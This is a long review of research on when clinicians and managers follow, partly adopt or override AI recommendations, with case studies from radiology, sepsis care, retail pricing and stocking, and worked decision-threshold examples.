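The chest radiologists still examined the individual circles despite their tool's good published results. As one of them pointed out, the radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. The radiologists' behaviour casts doubt on the view of one leader of AI research at the hospital, who thought that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well.

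### Was it a mistake to ignore the tools?

The disagreements at Urbanside are hard to judge without long-term patient outcomes. In one case, a breast radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a lesion that the tool had not marked. A second radiologist judged the new images benign. If the first radiologist had followed the tool, the woman might have avoided the extra tests. But following the tool could delay treatment for another woman whose cancer it had missed, so one benign result does not show that following it would be safe.

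There is better evidence on bone age, although it may concern a different tool. In the randomised trial registered as Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, radiologists saw an algorithm's estimate and made the final diagnosis themselves. Their estimates differed from the reference by an average of 5.4 months with the algorithm and 6.0 months without it. Differences of more than a year fell from 13.0% of cases to 9.3%. Bone-age software can evidently help, but the average gain was small and varied between centres. The trial also does not show who was right when Urbanside's radiologists disagreed with their own tool.

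*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a much larger study that followed disagreements over several years. It analysed 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a US hospital system, before and after the hospitals introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The software gives a yes-or-no result, and for a yes it adds an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. It does not show a probability.

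Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The gap largely reflects how few scans the software flagged, rather than a particular distrust of positive results. The software alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Because the software flagged only about 11% of scans, disagreements made up a much larger share of its positive results than of its negative ones.

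Radiologists rejected about 30% of the positive results in the first year, but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right. They may also have begun to accept them with less thought, which researchers call automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

The patient death rate and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot both stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced. This makes a large overall effect less likely, but it does not show that radiologists were right to override the software. They disagreed with it on only about 3% of scans, so the effects of those decisions could easily be too small to see in an average over all patients.

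Follow-up scans were also inconclusive. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the software, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the software had not, radiologist and software both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime. Patients who return for a second scan may also differ from those who do not.

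The same data show why an override rate is a poor measure of how carefully people consider advice. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image in the alert. The group that did so least (for 8% of alerts) and the group that did so most (45%) both agreed with 81% of positive results, while a group in between (26%) agreed with 91%. Two radiologists may therefore have the same override rate even if one rejects alerts without looking and the other after careful checks, much as the breast and chest radiologists did at Urbanside. However, cursor movements are only a rough measure of attention, because a radiologist can examine the same spot on the full scan.

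### Accepting part of a recommendation

Advice about treatment has more parts than a circle on an image, which a radiologist can accept or reject. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and may also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used the records of 18,143 intensive-care patients to rebuild a well-known model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends the treatment it estimates would most reduce deaths in each state. No trial had tested whether following its recommendations saved lives.

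Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each thought aloud while making decisions based on the past records of four real patients. They saw no AI advice for the first patient. For the second they saw a written recommendation, for the third they also saw the patient data that had most influenced the model, and for the fourth they saw scores for five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

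The clinicians matched the model's choice on both fluids and vasopressors in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not, though the second figure is based on only 24 decisions. The advice also seemed to lead some clinicians to depart from the usual treatment without adopting the model's. Agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made on their own fell from 63% to 50%, but only six of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice fully matched the model's advice. These differences were not statistically significant.

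The recordings suggest why the overall numbers changed so little. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case, and two always let it influence at least part of their decision. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, mostly following it when they were unsure. The largest group, 12 clinicians, weighed parts of the advice separately, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to leave the exact dose to the software.

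Doctors who negotiate follow part of the advice and override part of it, for example by giving the fluids now and the vasopressor two hours later. The researchers could not call this partial acceptance under-reliance, because nobody knew which treatment would have been best for these patients.

Clinicians liked the advice more when it came with explanations, but they did not follow it more often. They rated it 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they could see which patient data had influenced it than when they saw only text. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so familiarity may explain some of the increase. The scores for alternative treatments also showed that the model often rated several treatments almost equally. The written advice did not show this, so a treatment it recommended firmly could have scored barely higher than the others.

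### Advice that clinicians can check on the screen

Clinicians can question advice more easily when the software shows what the advice is based on. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested such a system, AICare, at three hospital sites in China. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. Its main graph shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, and a list ranks the test results behind the estimate. A language model adds a written summary. Unlike the tools at Urbanside, AICare gives both a probability and reasons, although it does not show how uncertain the probability is.

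Thirteen of the 16 participants worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics. Most were doctors, but the group also included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records. Nine people started with AICare and seven with the ordinary display. The researchers included cases in which the system's prediction was wrong.

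| | With AICare | Without AICare |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental workload (0 to 100)** | 41.55 | 47.49 |
| **Confidence in own assessment (1 to 5)** | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| **Correct assessments (eight participants)** | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Eight people assessed five cases in each condition, so the accuracy figures amount to 29 correct answers out of 40 against 25. The study therefore shows that participants felt more confident, but not that their added confidence was justified. Because participants did not first assess the same case alone, the study also cannot show how often the advice changed their minds.

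Participants gave AICare an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. In interviews, they said their trust grew when they could check the system's evidence against their own reasoning. One doctor liked being able to click on a date and see the test results behind the risk estimate. She usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, and she said the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". Screen recordings of 12 participants also showed them inspecting points on the graph and comparing past trends with current results. Senior clinicians did this more, but only three of the 12 were junior.

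Seeing the evidence also made mistakes more obvious. A chief physician distrusted the system when it gave high priority to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where this contradicted what she knew. Another doctor noticed that the written summary flagged "digestive system disease" although the recorded value was zero. She said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations build trust only when they are medically plausible.

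Clinicians reacted similarly to the sepsis advice. One compared a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The amount was so low because the model's dose categories came from past records, in which most four-hour periods involved little fluid. Another said "I'm rapidly losing faith" when the model recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. These reactions show how one strange recommendation can damage confidence in a system, but surprising recommendations were not necessarily wrong, since some evidence supports giving vasopressors early in sepsis.

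Clinicians also withheld trust because the software could not examine the patient. A doctor who used AICare pointed out that it cannot detect swelling or a subtle change in someone's mental state. In the sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians wanted more information from the bedside. One would have settled a disagreement about fluids by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded and by doing an ultrasound scan. A confidence score or an explanation of the existing data would not replace that examination. The clinicians in this study could not examine the patients either, and had roughly the same information as the model.

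## When is it reasonable to set aside advice of unknown certainty?

It is reasonable to set aside advice when, as far as the user can tell, it is too likely to be wrong to justify risking the harm a mistake would cause. The acceptable chance of error depends on the stakes, so two professionals can reasonably treat the same output differently.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, with no time for further tests. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it and C the cost of treating someone who does not. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the rule:

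act when p > C / (C + B)

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's values to it. For example, suppose a disease causes a serious complication in 20% of untreated patients, and treatment halves that risk but seriously harms 2% of the people who receive it. Treatment lowers a sick patient's risk of the complication by 10 percentage points but adds a 2-point risk of harm, so B is 8. A healthy patient gets only the added risk, so C is 2 and the threshold, C/(B + C), is 20%. If a patient minds harm from the treatment twice as much as harm from the disease, the 2 points count as 4. B then falls to 6, C rises to 4 and the threshold becomes 40%.

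### A blind spot that the clinician cannot see

Suppose an AI tool screens 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have a disease. For 800 of them, the tool flags 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. For the other 200, perhaps because their scans came from an older machine, both figures are 60%. The clinician does not know the second group exists.

| | First group (800) | Hidden group (200) | All patients |
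|---|---|---|---|
| **Sick patients flagged** | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| **Healthy patients flagged** | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| **Chance that a flag is right** | 50% | 14% | 37% |

This clinician can only assume that each flag has a 37% chance of being right. That is below the 40% threshold, so the clinician is right to ignore them all. Acting on every flag would produce 504 points of benefit (84 × 6) and 576 points of harm (144 × 4). Acting only on flags in the first group would produce a net gain of 144 points, but patients miss out on it because nobody has told the clinician where the tool fails.

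With a 20% threshold, the clinician acts on every flag. This is much better than ignoring them all, but in the hidden group it gains 12 × 8 = 96 points and loses 72 × 2 = 144. Not knowing about the two groups therefore leads to underuse when the threshold is between 37% and 50%, and to overuse when it is between 14% and 37%. Below 14% or above 50%, knowing about them would not change what the clinician does about a flag. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of a set of probabilities depends on where they lie relative to the threshold, even if their average and spread stay the same.

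The clinician who ignores every flag under-relies on the tool 84 times, once for each sick patient flagged, even though ignoring the flags is the best decision available. Counting under-reliance this way measures lost benefit but does not prove that the clinician's judgement was poor.

A confidence figure would not necessarily help. If the tool displayed "37%" beside every flag, the clinician would make the same decisions and would still lack information about the tool's limits.

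Patients without a flag are affected too. Only 2% of them are sick overall, but 7% of those in the hidden group are. If the treatment were so safe that the threshold for treating was 5%, the clinician would wrongly leave those in the hidden group untreated.

The collapsed-lung model described earlier had a similar gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that its positive results were right 90% of the time for patients with a chest drain and 60% for those without one. A doctor looking for a new collapsed lung needs the 60% figure. Chest drains are visible on an x-ray, so a doctor who knew about the problem could easily tell the groups apart. Image artefacts specific to one hospital, another cause of such failures according to *Beyond Metadata*, may be much harder to spot.

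The clinician in the example at least knows the 37% figure. Many users have only the system's own estimate, and treating it as accurate is risky. Dominitz and Manski (2025) study this practice, which they call plug-in prediction, in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. For example, one US guideline recommends considering a preventive drug when a model puts a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer above 1.66%. The right threshold for a correct model may be wrong for a flawed one, so Dominitz and Manski argue for choosing the model and the threshold together.

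They judge each choice by its maximum regret, which is the largest average loss it could cause compared with the best decision. Suppose the clinician knows only that a flag has between a 14% and a 50% chance of being right. With the 40% threshold, acting could lose up to 2.6 points per flag and ignoring could lose up to 1, so ignoring is safer. With the 20% threshold, acting could lose up to 0.6 points and ignoring up to 3, so acting is safer. A clinician can therefore have good grounds for a decision even with only a rough range of probabilities.

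### How far should a manager move towards an AI forecast?

A manager can often adopt part of a forecast. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next month, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 20. The AI forecast is 140. If the two forecasts' errors are independent and neither forecast tends to be too high or too low, the best combination weights each one by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation. If the AI's standard deviation is 10, the calculation is:

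(100/20² + 140/10²) / (1/20² + 1/10²) = 132

If the AI's standard deviation is 40, the same formula gives 108. The manager should move most of the way towards the AI forecast in the first case and only a fifth of the way in the second, but sees the same forecast of 140 in both.

A manager who doesn't know which case applies can still do better than guessing. Suppose both cases seem equally likely at first. A gap of 40 coats between the forecasts is more typical of an imprecise AI system. If errors are bell-shaped, seeing that gap raises the chance that the AI's standard deviation is 40 from 50% to about 62%, and the best estimate is 117 coats. Some scepticism about a surprising forecast is therefore reasonable, but sticking to 100 would be too cautious.

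That changes if the manager and the AI system make some of the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on last winter's unusual sales. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best estimate becomes 140 if the AI's standard deviation is 10, and 100 if it is 40. In both cases, the less precise forecast adds nothing to the more precise one. Knowing the AI forecast's precision therefore matters more when the two share errors, because the manager should either adopt the forecast completely or ignore it.

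Unequal costs also change the decision. If each coat short costs three times as much as each coat left over, the manager should order enough to meet demand 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, that order is about 138 coats when the AI is precise and 120 when it is not. An order well above the manager's best estimate may therefore reflect the cost of a shortage rather than excessive trust in the AI forecast.

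The manager could also compare the AI system's past forecasts with actual sales. In the independent case, this would move the estimate from 117 to either 132 or 108. Whether the comparison is worth an afternoon's work depends on what an error of 9 to 15 coats would cost.

### When checking is worth the effort

Doctors can often check a flag before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

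For the patient with a 40% treatment threshold, suppose a second test settles the diagnosis with certainty, but its burden in time, money and discomfort is 1 point. The test is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is between 17% and 75%. Below that range it finds too few sick patients, and above it the test spares too few healthy patients from treatment. At 37%, the doctor should test, although ignoring the flag was better when no test was available. If the burden is 2.5 points, the test is never worthwhile and the doctor should ignore the flag.

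The breast radiologists at Urbanside may have been in a similar position, and a brief look at each mark may have been enough. Nobody measured whether checking the marks was worth the effort, so their behaviour may have been reasonable.

The burden of consulting an AI system can also outweigh the benefit. In the mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a doctor choosing between two treatments benefits from the AI system only when fairly unsure. As a simple illustration, suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the burden of consulting it is equivalent to losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. A doctor who is 78% sure of the right treatment should then decide alone, while one who is 60% sure should consult the system and follow its advice. Neither doctor can work this out without knowing how accurate the system is.

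### Why people dislike unknown odds

These calculations assume that people should act on their best estimate, however little evidence supports it. Many people are reluctant to do so. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, and Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the classic examples.

Ellsberg asked people how they would bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One urn had 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other was unknown. A correct bet would win $100. Most people had no preference between red and black, but they preferred the known urn for either bet. No set of probabilities can justify preferring the known urn for both colours, because that would mean red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, yet the two chances must add up to 100%.

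A second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often preferred betting on red to betting on black, but also preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice proposed by the statistician L. J. Savage, requires people to disregard any outcome that pays the same whichever option they choose. The second pair of bets only adds yellow to both bets in the first pair, so these preferences violate the principle. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their preferences after seeing the conflict. The pattern is common but far from universal. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experimental studies in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59%.

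Ellsberg suggested that people in this position also consider the worst result they could reasonably expect. His rule scores each option as follows, where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1:

score = ρ × (expected result on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst reasonable expected result)

Suppose a radiologist is right about 70% of scans of a certain kind. The best estimate of a new tool's accuracy is 74%, but it could be as low as 55%. The radiologist scores the tool by averaging these two figures, with weight ρ on the best estimate. If ρ is 0.5, the tool scores 64.5 and the radiologist does not rely on it. If ρ is 0.8, it scores 70.2 and the radiologist does. The best estimate is the same in both cases, and if it is correct, the more cautious radiologist gives up four correct diagnoses in every 100 scans.

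Ellsberg expected this rule to favour familiar practices over innovations, because the risks of a familiar practice seem known. He added that such confidence may be "self-deceptive". Urbanside's radiologists did not get full feedback on their own diagnoses, so their accuracy may have been almost as uncertain as the tool's. Comparing a supposedly known 70% with an unknown 74% would then be biased against the tool.

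Ambiguity aversion does not always make a doctor less likely to act on AI advice. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) show in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* that it makes treatment more attractive when the diagnosis is ambiguous, but less attractive when the treatment's effect is ambiguous.

Ambiguity aversion explains rejecting a treatment with uncertain effects, such as the untested doses recommended by the sepsis model, better than it explains ignoring a warning of disease. In the hidden-group example, the patient with a 40% threshold loses 20 points if sick and untreated, 14 if sick and treated, and 4 if healthy and treated. At the best estimate of 37% for the chance of disease, the average loss is 7.7 points with treatment and 7.4 without, so the doctor should ignore the flag. In the worst case, where the chance is 50%, the average loss is 9 points with treatment and 10 without.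 A doctor who gives the worst case enough weight will therefore treat the patient.

Whether doctors want to test first also depends on what they would do without a test. According to *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, an ambiguous diagnosis makes testing more attractive to ambiguity-averse doctors who would otherwise not treat, but less attractive to those who would otherwise treat.

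### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

The argument against ambiguity aversion is clearest when both of Ellsberg's single-urn bets depend on the same draw. Someone who holds the two popular bets, on red and on "black or yellow", wins exactly $100 whichever ball comes out. So does someone who holds the two unpopular bets, so paying extra for the popular pair would be foolish. *On rereading Savage* (2021) accepts this argument for a single draw but considers the case less clear for separate bets on independent draws.

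In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that if we treat aversion to unknown probabilities as rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision. This objection is serious in medicine, where a doctor who dislikes uncertainty ought to welcome a free test result.

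Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that consistency is only one part of rationality, and that beliefs should also be supported by evidence. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, but nobody knows the probabilities. The official could invent a figure and calculate the best policy from it, but would struggle to defend that choice to bereaved parents. They describe two common alternatives, following the default and planning for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, and think that some situations have no perfectly rational choice.

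A clinician who has no evidence about how a tool performs on local patients can reasonably set aside its advice. The case for doing so is much weaker once the hospital has checked several hundred of the tool's flags and found that 37% were right. The clinician then needs a specific reason to distrust that figure, such as signs that this patient is unlike those whose flags were checked.

### Do clinicians need reasons if a system is reliable?

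Some philosophers argue that clinicians need to know why an AI system reached its result, even if they know how often it is right. Holm (2023) contrasts two positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Explanation View, clinicians are justified in using an opaque output only if they have an explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

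Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs are effective. They also doubt that current explanations of an AI system's output give the real reasons for it. A heat map may show which part of a lung image affected the output without showing which feature of that part did. The clinician then guesses, probably choosing whatever feature already seemed important.

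Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that testing can establish reliability without explanations, but argue that reasons help doctors improve their own judgement. In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and the AI system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. She can also use that knowledge with later patients.

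If the system is opaque but known to be more accurate than doctors, a doctor who disagrees with it faces a dilemma. If she keeps to her plan, she is probably choosing the worse treatment. If she defers, she abandons her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues see as a threat to her integrity. She would also find it hard to explain the decision.

A doctor deciding whether to set aside a system's advice needs to know how reliable the system is when the two disagree about similar patients, not just how accurate each is overall. Suppose the system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the doctor in 85%, with independent errors. They disagree in 22% of cases, and the system is right in only 61% of those. That still favours the system, but a little extra information from the bedside could make the doctor more likely to be right.

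An explanation can sometimes show whether a particular output is reliable. If it showed that the collapsed-lung model was responding to a chest drain, a doctor would know to discount the result. But a hospital could give the same warning by testing the model separately on patients with and without drains. Good evidence about subgroups, unlike an average accuracy figure, can therefore largely replace an explanation when someone is deciding whether to follow a particular output.

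Lim and colleagues consider whether a language model could instead write the justification for an opaque system's recommendation. They compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled orator to defend every decision. The orator could make a bad decision sound convincing, so the arguments would be little help in judging it. Lim and colleagues therefore want explanations that closely match how the system reached its result.

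Patients also have some questions that evidence of reliability does not answer. In Holm's example, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy to treat a woman's cancer. To take part in the decision, she needs to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, and she cannot learn that from the system's accuracy. Holm therefore thinks validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients should make together. The threshold rule supports part of this argument. A reliable system can estimate the probability of disease, but the values of B and C depend on how the patient feels about the possible outcomes.

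Lim and colleagues accept that a more accurate opaque system may be a better choice for doctors than an explainable one, especially in an emergency, when there is little time to examine reasons. They cite a study of cardiac arrest in children outside hospital, in which each extra minute before the ambulance crew arrived reduced the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

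## How do managers treat AI forecasts and recommendations?

Managers often override AI recommendations or adjust their decisions only partway towards them. In one large field experiment, overrides reduced profit on established products but raised it on new ones, where managers had knowledge that the software lacked. Few studies of managers have varied what a system discloses about its certainty, so most can't establish whether missing information about certainty is why managers hold back.

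### Slow feedback and competing targets

A shop manager who cuts the price of a coat cannot find out how many would have sold at the old price, and sales also depend on the weather and on what competitors do. The decision therefore has no right answer to check it against, whereas a suspicious spot on a scan either is cancer or is not, even if the radiologist never learns which.

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that people may hesitate to use AI when uncertainty is high because even good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of selling well. A manager who stocks it on the software's advice still has a 30% chance of being left with unsold goods, and of having to explain them to people who already know the outcome.

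Managers' targets can conflict. For example, a price cut that clears the shelves may bring in less money than a higher price that leaves some stock unsold. Managers also hear things that never reach the software, such as a supplier's remark that a new part is selling fast. They may therefore override an AI recommendation because they have a different aim or better information, not because they distrust AI.

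### Credit ratings over three sessions

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with help from an AI system that was more accurate than they were. Each study had three sessions, so the researchers could see how people's use of the advice changed. (This is a different team from the one that interviewed bankers and clinicians about their systems.)

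An earlier conference paper, Lee, Woo and colleagues' *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, describes two such experiments. Over about two months, 257 MBA and final-year business students in South Korea each rated 30 anonymised companies on a scale from 1 (best) to 20 (cannot be graded). The students and the AI system had the same 18 facts about each company, including its assets and annual sales, and about half the students also saw the company's rating from the year before. They gave a first rating, saw the AI system's rating and chose whether to revise their own. After each session they learned how well they had done overall, but not which ratings were wrong.

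The students chose to revise in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions, about a third. They were more likely to revise when the AI system's rating was far from their own, but they then closed a smaller share of the gap. The researchers measured that share as follows:

dependence = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

A student who starts at 8, sees a rating of 14 and settles on 10 scores 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. A student who moves all the way to 14 would score about 1. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure "anchoring".

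Across the six studies, people's first ratings moved closer to the AI system's from session to session. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary from the Journal of Management Studies, reports that accuracy and dependence on the advice also rose. Most people still settled on a rating between their own and the AI system's. Seeing last year's rating made their first ratings less like the AI system's, but they followed the advice more readily when last year's rating was close to it.

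In these studies, people who moved their estimates further towards the advice made smaller errors, so on average participants relied on it too little. Some caution about a surprising figure is still reasonable, as the coat forecast example showed.

The summary's description of people's trust as "guarded" is an inference from their ratings. The conference paper acknowledges that its experiments did not measure psychological factors such as confidence. Three of the same researchers examined trust in a related study, *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI* (Lee, Cho and Woo, 2026). It found that people's performance affected how much they trusted the AI system, but that this trust did not predict whether they later adopted its advice. The extent to which they saw the AI system as the cause of their results did predict adoption.

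The two conference experiments did not test missing certainty either, because they did not compare advice with and without confidence information. The researchers warned all participants that the advice would not be 100% accurate. The system's typical error (its root mean squared error) was about 2.5 grades. The conference paper says this means the true rating would be within 2.5 grades of the advice 99% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the correct figure would be about 68%, and a 99% range would extend about 6.5 grades either way. A manager given only the figure of 2.5 might well misread the system's accuracy too.

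In one supplementary study, people anchored on their first rating slightly more strongly when the advice came from a human than when it came from AI. Their reluctance to change their ratings was therefore not specific to AI, which makes missing information about certainty a less likely explanation. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results, so it matters less that the participants in the two conference experiments were students.

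### Personnel decisions and AI that acts alone

Managers also decide whether their company should use an AI system at all. Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?*, which reports four experiments with 2,025 people from Germany and the UK. All of them had management experience, according to Lau's *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, a summary of the research. Participants read short descriptions of AI tools, which ranged from software that only monitored information to software that carried out decisions by itself. Three experiments compared tools for personnel work with tools for finance, and the fourth compared personnel tools with marketing tools.

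Participants saw more risk in using AI for personnel decisions than for finance or marketing, and were less willing to invest in it. The fourth experiment asked about willingness to use the tool, which was also lower for personnel work. Chief executives and department heads in that experiment responded much like other managers.

Acceptance also fell when the software carried out decisions without a person checking them first. Giving the software more tasks did not have the same effect if a person kept control, which suggests managers care about being able to stop a mistake before it does harm.

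These experiments varied the business area and the software's autonomy, but not what managers knew about its accuracy. Participants may have assumed that AI makes more mistakes about people than about budgets, in which case a published error rate might have reassured them. They may also have thought that a mistake about someone's job does more harm, or that personnel work needs empathy and involves private data. Gieselmann and colleagues favour the last two explanations, which also fit a meta-analysis of 163 studies described in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*. It found that people prefer AI to humans only when they think AI is more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment.

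The experiments also measured attitudes to imaginary tools, not how often managers would override a real one.

### When overrides lost money and when they helped

The best evidence on the cost of overrides comes from a US chain that sells replacement car parts. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store, but the buyers rejected more than half of its choices. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right, using more than 30,000 products. The researchers randomly assigned stores to two groups, and for 12 months the company followed the buyers' overrides in one group and ignored them in the other.

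George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most products were established or in decline.

The researchers' explanation is that new products have no sales history for software to learn from, while buyers can ask suppliers about them. Car dealers handle most repairs while a car is under warranty and buy parts directly from manufacturers, so manufacturers know which new parts are failing before the retail chain sells any. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often exchange such information.

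The buyers did not know when their judgement would beat the software's. A notice that a product had too little sales history for a reliable forecast might have helped them choose when to override, but the trial did not test one. The trial measured the effect of overrides but did not examine why buyers made them.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had a more favourable result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts fed into a stocking algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. Knowledge of new products is unlikely to explain most of this gain, because only 521 of the 17,476 products studied were in their growth stage. If all products earned about the same, even a 23% gain on those 521 would have raised the average by less than 1%.

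The two experiments don't establish whether managers should correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, because they differed in other ways too, including the decisions involved. In the second, a more accurate forecast did not necessarily bring more profit, so a manager's adjustments should be judged on both accuracy and profit.

Managers' adjustments have had mixed results. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a parts retailer whose managers overrode about 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. Their decisions to override or accept a recommendation were right 53% of the time. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse,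 while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Managers sometimes override recommendations out of habit. The fashion retailer Zara introduced software to recommend price cuts in its end-of-season sales, after a 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers could choose a different price. Their bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the advice, but many did not. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed their decisions in the winter 2010 sale.

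| | Countries where Zara owned the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the recommended price** | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| **Set a lower price** | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| **Set a higher price** | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone. Before they had the software, they cut prices whenever a product looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also merged price groups to have fewer decisions to make. Both habits can lose money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell 70 at €60 or all 100 at €40. The lower price brings in €4,000 instead of €4,200.

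Managers evidently kept their old habits. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week a product would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price group raised it by 2.6 points. Franchise managers were also more likely to override when stock was selling slowly, but slightly less likely when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad to hand over some of the work.

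Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared the money taken in the sale with the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier, which gave managers a reference point for judging the current score. Franchise managers' agreement with the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

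Agreement with the software rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed it least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Chance may explain part of this, because unusually low or high figures tend to move back towards the average. Zara also changed the screen for everyone at once, so the comparison between the two types of country is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

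Neither change showed managers how certain a recommended price was, so the study is better evidence that managers need figures they can interpret than that they need confidence information. The study also did not measure how individual overrides affected revenue. The pilot suggests that using the software raised revenue, but some of the later overrides may have been right.

### When seeing the reasons led to more overrides

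DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, found that managers at a large fashion company followed an AI system less often when they could see how it worked. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers resisted AI because it is opaque. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

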